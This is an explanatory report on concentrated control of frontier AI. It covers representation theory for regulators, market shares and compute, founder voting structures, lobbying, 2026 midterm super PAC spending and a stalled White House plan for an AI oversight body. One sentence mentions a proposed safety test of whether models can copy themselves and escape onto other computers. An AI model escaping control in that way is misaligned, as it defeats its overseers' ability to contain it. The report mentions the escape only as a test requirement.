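# Concentrated power over AI and whether its regulators can represent the public

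## What is the AI elite, and what would make a regulator representative?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can use the same model to draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question. OpenAI's GPT-4, which US senators were discussing in May 2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is. Only a handful of companies build frontier systems, and inside each company a small group decides what a model may do, how much testing it needs and when it goes on sale.

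The AI elite means the people who make or can sway decisions about AI: executives, founders, major investors, senior researchers and their close allies in government. The term does not imply that they share a programme. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, complained of an AI "oligopoly" in a 2022 commentary for Fortune, but the people Wallach described had clashing politics and little wish to rule directly. Their influence came from wealth, and they shared a desire to keep their position. Power concentration is the broader process in which fewer people hold a growing share of economic or political power, with weaker checks on them.

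A regulator is a public body with legal authority over an industry. It sets standards, tests products or makes companies test them, grants licences, and penalises firms that break the rules. In the United States a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and nobody may build a nuclear plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar agency for AI at a Senate subcommittee hearing, the printed record of which is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would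 audit the results.

Regulatory capture is a familiar failure in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Some industries have a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry runs or funds and which sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public supervisor.

### Too few, too unlike the public, or impossible to remove

Critics of the AI elite tend to treat three complaints as one. They say that too few people make the decisions, and that those people differ from everyone else in wealth, education, sex, place of residence and ideas about a good future. They also say that the decision-makers are unaccountable, because nobody outside the group can demand reasons from them or remove them.

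Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Breaking a large AI company into five would put more people in charge, but the new firms would hire from the same pool. A president is one person and usually richer than most voters, though voters can remove a president. Two hundred residents chosen by lottery would look much like the country, but voters could not remove any of them. "Democratic control of AI" could mean fixing any of the three problems, and its supporters do not always say which.

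### The case for leaving it to experts

Technocracy is rule by people who hold power because of their technical expertise rather than because the public chose them. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) draws on the physicist Étienne Klein to present a serious defence of the idea, which is mostly used as an insult, alongside the case for public participation. Whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a question of fact, and a majority vote does not change the answer. Some people are much better than others at finding that answer, so a procedure that weighs every opinion equally wastes their knowledge. Outsiders also tend to misread ordinary scientific disagreement, and the press exaggerates both the dangers of AI and its promise. Models also change faster than any public consultation can run. Ter-Minassian cites the Covid-19 lockdowns as a case where expertise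 rightly overrode opinion.

The Covid example supports less than it seems to. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but epidemiology couldn't determine how many months of school were worth giving up to prevent them. Licensing an AI model also requires both technical estimates and a value judgment. Suppose tests show that a model would raise the yearly chance of some disaster from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, and that it would also speed up cancer research. Engineers can claim authority over the two probabilities, but they have no special standing to decide whether the faster research is worth the added risk.

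Cremer and Kemp (2021) based their argument in *Democratising Risk* on that gap. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk (roughly, threats of human extinction or an equally permanent loss), so they were criticising their own field. They argued that its dominant outlook combines three uncommon beliefs: that technology should carry us beyond the human condition (transhumanism), that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive now. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader view that acts should be judged by their consequences. In another, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider public would accept transhumanist premises, so their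 claim that the field is unrepresentative is more a well-motivated guess than a finding.

The values matter because they determine what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp read the field's original definition of existential catastrophe as covering a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress, which puts that future in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Their AI example is the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years but recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Someone who does not particularly want the technology could accept all of Ord's probabilities and recommend one of those alternatives.

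Cremer and Kemp therefore want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and not proceed until ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk, approve them. They borrow the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of "elite": people who hold decision-making power but whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to pick. They also note that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say the outlook suits elites who are contributing to the risk.

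The worry is older than AI policy. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physics paper from 2000, objected that the managers of experimental facilities picked the scientists who then decided, by their own criteria, what chance of catastrophe was acceptable. It noted that those criteria might not match public opinion, or even the opinion of experts in risk analysis.

Cremer and Kemp concede that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. One could also argue that a small research field with unusual values does little harm while other fields lean other ways. That is a fair defence of scholars, but not of a regulator, whose single answer binds everyone. Cremer and Kemp's argument is therefore stronger against a technocratic AI agency than against the academics they set out to criticise.

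Cremer and Kemp also claim that diverse groups judge better, but this claim is shakier. It relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse team of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform team whose members are individually better. Those problem-solvers all share one measure of success, whereas people who disagree about acceptable risk do not. The public also won't always side with the experts' critics, or do so for reasons those critics like. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Anyone who wants the public to set the level of acceptable risk has to accept that it may refuse technologies like these.

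### What "representative" can mean

Most later writers on representation start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). For Pitkin, to represent is to "make present again", and there are several ways of doing it, each with its own test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* groups authorisation and accountability as the formal side of representation and adds three more senses: descriptive, symbolic and substantive (acting for others).

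Suppose a country creates an AI Licensing Commission with nine members, whom the president nominates and parliament confirms for a single seven-year term. All nine are computer scientists or lawyers, and seven are men. The commission publishes written reasons for every licence. A rival design gives the same powers and the same duty to publish reasons to 150 residents chosen by a new lottery each year.

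| Sense of representation | Its test | Nine appointed experts | 150 residents drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did the members gain power by a proper process? | Yes, through president and parliament | Yes, if the law makes the lottery the process, though nobody chose them by name |
| Accountability | Can the public get reasons, and punish bad decisions? | Reasons yes, punishment no | Reasons yes, punishment no |
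| Descriptive | Do the members resemble the public? | No | Roughly, yes |
| Symbolic | Do people accept the members as standing for them? | Depends on trust in experts | Depends on trust in the lottery |
| Acting for others | Do the decisions serve the public's interests? | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Authorisation establishes that the nine commissioners hold their offices legitimately, but not that they will behave well in them. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two parts of accountability: explaining what one did and why, and facing a sanction for doing it badly. The commissioners explain themselves in every licence decision, but they serve a single fixed term and cannot be reappointed, so they have little reason to fear a sanction.

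Experts have their best claim to represent the public under "acting for others". Someone who acts for others can be a delegate, who does what constituents say they want, or a trustee, who does what he or she thinks best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who gives up his own judgement for their opinion betrays them. Pitkin explains that Burke believed interests are objective and independent of any particular person's opinions. If the public's interest in AI is like that, nine expert commissioners can work it out without asking anyone, and technocracy becomes a form of representation. But people's interest in running or avoiding a risk seems to consist partly of what they want. Under Pitkin's own test, a representative must act in people's interest in a way that responds to their wishes. Commissioners who never find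 out what the public wants would fail that test even if their decisions turned out well.

The lottery panel has a different weakness. Pitkin held that descriptive representation leaves "no room" for accountability, because we judge a sample by how closely it matches the population, whatever it goes on to decide. Mansbridge offers a partial answer, arguing that sanctions matter most where representatives want something different from the people they represent. Where both already want the same things, it makes more sense to select representatives carefully and then ask them to explain their decisions. But Mansbridge had in mind voters picking someone they agree with. A lottery matches the public only as a group, so any single member may want something quite unusual.

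One reason to want representatives who resemble the people they represent, the political theorist Anne Phillips argues, is that members of excluded groups bring up interests that everyone else has overlooked. Mansbridge thinks resemblance is worth having only under certain conditions, such as when people have not yet worked out what their interests are. That condition fits AI fairly well. A nurse whose hospital has just started using a diagnostic model may have no settled position for a lobbyist to present to a regulator, but another nurse on the regulator's board might see the problem. Still, one nurse on a board of nine cannot represent all nurses, let alone all patients. The philosopher Iris Marion Young illustrated this limit with a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

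### Routes to representation

Designers of an AI regulator have five main routes to choose from, and can combine them.

- Election: voters choose the regulator's leaders, or the politicians who appoint them, and can later vote them out.
- Reserved seats: the law keeps places on the governing board for groups such as consumers or workers.
- Public comment: the regulator publishes a draft rule and anyone may write in before it becomes final.
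- Lottery, or sortition: a random draw picks members of a public body, most often a citizens' assembly, whose members resemble the public, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.
- Mass consultation: organisers gather the views of thousands or millions of people online, increasingly with AI to sort them.

Mini-public is the general name for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, such as citizens' juries and deliberative polls. Most mini-publics only advise, so their influence depends largely on uptake, meaning how far a government or company acts on their recommendations. Ter-Minassian distinguishes participatory democracy, which aims for breadth by involving as many people as possible, from deliberative democracy, which aims for depth by giving a smaller group time, trained moderators and access to experts. Public comment and mass consultation are participatory in this sense,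 while assemblies are deliberative.

### How the idea reached AI policy

At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of the AI industry, sided with Altman. Marcus asked for a Cabinet-level organisation, a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and a monitoring agency with authority to recall products already in use. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce, but conceded to Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers.

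Senator John Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run such an agency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to send recommendations for other people. Officials often ask industry for names, and a recommendation does not amount to regulatory capture, but Altman was offering to suggest who might run the agency that would license his own company.

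Five weeks later, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) responded in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that neither Altman nor Marcus had mentioned the public. This was slightly unfair to Altman, who had told Coons that policymakers and "the world as a whole" should be able to set the values of AI models. But the agency Altman described to Kennedy gave ordinary people no role. The article proposed a global assembly, chosen by lottery, to agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights for its development. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for particular countries, and online consultation would let far more people contribute. Landemore and colleagues accepted that AI agencies "may be part of the solution" but did not explain how an assembly would connect to one.

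They also left open exactly who would design and run the assemblies. The United Nations would commission them and leave the other work to groups that included former assembly members, specialists in participatory democracy and "leaders in A.I." According to the disclosures under the article, Landemore was advising an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI and had research support from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. Sorota worked at Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. None of this counts against the proposal on its merits, but AI money already supported some of the work on how the public might check the AI elite, and the plan would have given AI leaders a role in designing that check.

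## How concentrated is control of frontier AI?

Companies released 87 of the 95 AI models on one widely used list of notable models from 2025, and universities working alone released one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts industry's share at 91.6%. Frontier AI has clearly moved out of the universities, but this share doesn't measure how concentrated it is among companies. The three developers with the most models, OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11), account for 44% of the list, a lower concentration than in many ordinary industries.

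The list is a poor guide to control, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into building AI, picks the entries by hand for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation, and the list counts a modest research model the same as one with a billion users. A better way to assess control is to trace what a frontier model depends on.

### Chips, computers, money and staff

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, which designs its chips and has TSMC make them, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the computing capacity of specialised AI chips), according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need.

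A few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to its in-house chips.

The companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the suppliers come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Capacity is given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

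| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who mainly owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

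The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 36% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Epoch AI likewise judged that the top developers together probably used under half of the world's supply. The rest runs advertising systems, search features and thousands of smaller customers' projects. A newcomer who wants compute in bulk will probably have to rent it from a company that also builds or funds frontier models.

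The sums involved rule out most newcomers anyway. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported from the company's prospectus that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a private share sale alongside it. That is less than the $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure that *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found in the filing that preceded the listing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes the leases.

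Specialised staff are the hardest layer to measure. Stanford HAI sorts AI researchers and developers by country, education and sex. The United States has more of them than any other country, although the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. No country comes close to equal numbers of men and women; Saudi Arabia, which has one of the higher shares of women, reaches 32.3%. These figures don't show how many of the people who can train a frontier model work for the same five employers.

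### The 88% figure

According to a commonly cited estimate, three firms account for 88% of enterprise use of language models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. The estimate is also a year old, and this market changes quickly.

Suppose it is right. Economists summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The index for three firms that share 88% depends on how they split it, but it has a floor. Two firms with equal shares *a* contribute 2*a*². If one of them takes *d* points from the other, they contribute (*a* + *d*)² + (*a* − *d*)² = 2*a*² + 2*d*², which is always more. The lowest total therefore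 comes from an equal split:

3 × (88/3)² = 88²/3 ≈ 2,581

Menlo's actual split gives 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. The remaining 12% of the market adds 144 if it is a single firm and almost nothing if it is many tiny firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and regulators presume that a merger adding more than 100 points to such a market would harm competition. A high score is not illegal by itself, but a merger between any two of the three largest firms would add more than 1,100 points, so regulators would almost certainly challenge it.

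Newer figures are available for cloud computing, where companies rent machines over the internet, from a source with less obvious reason to favour anyone. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports shares from the market researchers Synergy Research Group for a quarter in which customers spent $168 billion. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with Alibaba and Oracle on 4% each. The index for the whole market is roughly 1,360, well under the threshold. Amazon had lost three points in a year, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. These figures cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so they can't replace Menlo's, but they suggest that the cloud market is more open than the market for frontier models.

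### Why so few firms reach the frontier

Most of the cost of a model comes before it has any customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. If spending was split the same way, research and training cost about $8 billion that year. OpenAI has around a billion users, so it needs to recover about $8 from each. A rival that spent as much but had 50 million users would need to recover $160 from each.

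The shortage of chips makes this concentration worse. Chip factories take years to build, and the customers who can promise the largest orders furthest ahead are best placed to get chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Users also help the leading developers stay ahead. Their payments, and the investment that follows, buy more compute, which helps train better models. Developers learn from users' conversations where their current models fail. Epoch estimates that revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world total grew in 2025.

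Cloud firms have also bought shares in the companies they supply. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing, according to Zinner, and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. Google therefore rents computing capacity to Anthropic, owns part of it and helps finance it, while selling a competing model. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance the purchases, bought about $1 billion of shares. SpaceX rents spare computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

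The Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't account for ties between firms because it treats every firm as independent. If Anthropic and Google counted as one firm, the index calculated from Menlo's market shares would be 4,450 instead of 2,770. That would overstate Google's control, since the Anthropic stock that Google holds as a business partner carries no votes. But a cloud provider has some influence over a customer even without a vote, especially when the customer has few alternatives.

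### Who holds the decisive votes

A few people can outvote everyone else at most of these companies. The figures for companies other than Anthropic date from 2025 or earlier.

| Company | Who holds the decisive votes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, and a trust with five seats | One share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes; another lets the trust elect most directors |
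| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | It appoints and removes the company's directors, with about 26% of the equity |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each give them just over half of all votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each give about 61% of all votes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% of votes on about 42% of the equity, before SpaceX bought xAI |
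| Nvidia | Nobody | Each share has one vote, and chief executive Jensen Huang owns under 4% |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), the company's filing to go public, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock can't dilute the share, and that it lapses only when fewer than three of the founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away 98% of those shares and keep their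 say over the Class F vote. Anthropic told investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, has the power to choose most of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust began with the right to elect one of five directors and would later elect three. Four trustees were serving when Anthropic filed: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished people, but they are not a representative sample of the public. Under the trust's original design, sitting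 trustees elect new ones, so the public has no way to remove them.

It is also unclear how much the trust could do against the founders' wishes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expected the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. The trust would matter more once enough of them had left.

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him, but not the staff or money to run the company afterwards. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has held the power to appoint and remove the company's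 directors, and nearly the same people, including Altman, have sat on both boards.

There is a reasonable case for founder control. Ordinary shareholders want returns, and a founder who can ignore them can delay a product or turn down a dangerous contract. Investors seem content with this arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class fell 2.4 points behind. But founder control also lets a founder rush. Abolishing shares with extra votes would do little for the public, because the largest shareholders would then have the most votes. At Nvidia, the largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock.

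### Close rivals and downloadable models

The strongest evidence against entrenched control is how often the lead changes. In October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's newest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Customers notice these changes. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was considered disappointing, and Mowshowitz attributed the disappointment partly to unpopular Claude releases and an impressive competitor from OpenAI.

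The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, also fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) in under two years, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index. A monopolist would have had little reason to pass on savings of that size.

Open-weight models counter concentrated control in a different way. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable machines can then run or modify it without permission. The best are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's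 *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

Smaller organizations can also build good models. Stanford HAI says OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparable" slightly overstates the similarity, since on the mathematics exam that the index charts, the previous version, OLMo 3, scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%. Still, a hospital or a city government could do a great deal with a model at that level without relying on OpenAI.

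Open weights give people control over how they use a model, but much less control over the frontier. Someone using a recent Kimi model has no say in what OpenAI trains next, and running a large model still requires chips from the same few suppliers. The developer of an open model can also keep its next one closed. Publishing weights is irreversible, so it weakens regulators' control as well as companies'. The recall power that Gary Marcus asked the Senate for would not reach copies already on thousands of private machines.

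### Whether competition spreads power

Competition between these firms gives customers leverage over prices, features and reliability, but almost none over whether a company builds a particular model or how much risk it imposes on others. People who never buy AI products have no leverage, though they would bear the same risks.

New competitors don't necessarily bring in new people. SpaceX became a serious rival under Musk, who was already one of the world's richest men and had helped found OpenAI. Amazon, which has its own open-weight model, is a large shareholder in Anthropic. Chinese developers are an exception, since they have their own owners and answer to a different government. They divide power between countries, but they give American and Chinese citizens no new way to hold the developers in either country to account.

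Competition can also leave each company less able to slow AI development. In October 2026, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as ruling out most of a slowdown unless the whole industry joined in. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure is a modelled guess, but it is small because Anthropic's rivals can keep training while it waits. A monopolist could have delayed the frontier by the full six weeks, though nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

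## How does control of AI become political influence?

AI companies can gain political influence by paying lobbyists, funding election campaigns, exchanging staff with the government and selling it systems that it comes to depend on. They also employ many of the people lawmakers need for technical advice. The evidence about these channels is uneven because companies must disclose much of this spending, but a phone call from a chief executive to the president becomes public only if somebody talks about it.

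### Lobbying

Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year.

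These totals don't show what the money bought. Companies lobby harder when they expect new rules, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links the third-quarter surge to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. Record spending may therefore mean an industry is losing influence. Anthropic and Meta also disagree about regulation, so adding up their budgets overstates the pressure behind any one policy.

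The disclosure rules miss some of the most valuable lobbying. Federal law requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client or employer, so a chief executive who occasionally calls the president doesn't have to register.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

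The money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, the largest network, got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, which received $20 million from Anthropic, backed candidates who favoured stronger safeguards.

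*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked both networks for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the totals. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. The money may have decided the race, but Lasher had once worked for the district's retiring congressman, which may also have helped him, so the result alone doesn't show whether the money was decisive. Bores told The Intercept that the money mainly drew more attention to AI as a political issue.

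The general election went badly for the industry. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost, and so did the South Carolina candidate who was their largest general election bet. White found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Across those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

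Crypto groups probably supplied most of the $103 million in White's count. By late October, the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending, a few million dollars, into contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash, so it could have changed that balance by spending heavily in the final week.

The losses don't prove that the money was wasted, either. White notes that most of the races these industries entered were for safe seats that their candidates were always going to win. Donating to a certain winner doesn't change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor afterwards. Other state legislators also saw what happened to Bores, and some may now hesitate to write an AI bill. This deterrent effect is speculative, but it could matter more than any seat.

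### Staff who move between industry and government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were the main architects of the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In November 2025, The New York Times reported that Sacks, while in government, had kept at least 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI. He had ethics waivers from the White House and disputed the story.

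By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Three months later Krishnan was on a list of possible leaders for a new standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. The Information reported the list, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It also included Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Paul Christiano, who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising the government office that tests frontier models. The organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on the list.

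A government that barred people with industry ties would have trouble hiring anyone who had worked on a frontier model. But hiring them can favour industry even if nobody is corrupt. An official who hopes to work for AI companies later has a reason not to anger them now, and someone who has spent a career investing in technology may sincerely believe that what is good for the sector is good for the country.

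### Systems and knowledge the government lacks

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract led to a public dispute in February 2026, when the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

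Two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then Anthropic had built Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public as too dangerous. The government could punish the company but was reluctant to give up its models. Anthropic's leverage was also temporary, since Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos, and an agency that can switch suppliers depends more on the industry than on any one firm.

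Companies hold a similar advantage in expertise. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models that companies submit voluntarily, but some of the people planning the new standards body doubt that the center has the resources for increasingly complex tests.

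"Near-monopoly" describes developers' knowledge of their unreleased models much better than their general knowledge of AI, for which the term is too strong. A senator can ask a professor how language models work, but the professor can't say what an unreleased model did in testing last week unless the developer cooperates.

### The stalled order on an AI regulator

In the summer of 2026 the White House drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. More than 3,000 of those firms fund FINRA, some have representatives on its board, and it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would have tested advanced models before wide release. The Information's *Trump Administration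 Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen the draft.

Reporters agree much less about why the plan stalled. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg and Trump discussed it by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. A second anonymous source said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg had asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

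The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had each met Trump in recent weeks to object to the plan for a private AI oversight body, and that the plan had stalled, according to a summary by 정 (2026) in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. The Journal cited several unnamed sources. A week later, The Information also attributed the stall to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang.

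Three news organisations give similar accounts, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. The executives very likely objected, but it is less certain that they changed the outcome, because Trump already disliked regulation and Sacks, who was close to him, was arguing against it. On 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) relayed reports that the plan had stalled, so later meetings can't have caused the stall. In early September, an official told Politico that the plan was still under consideration.

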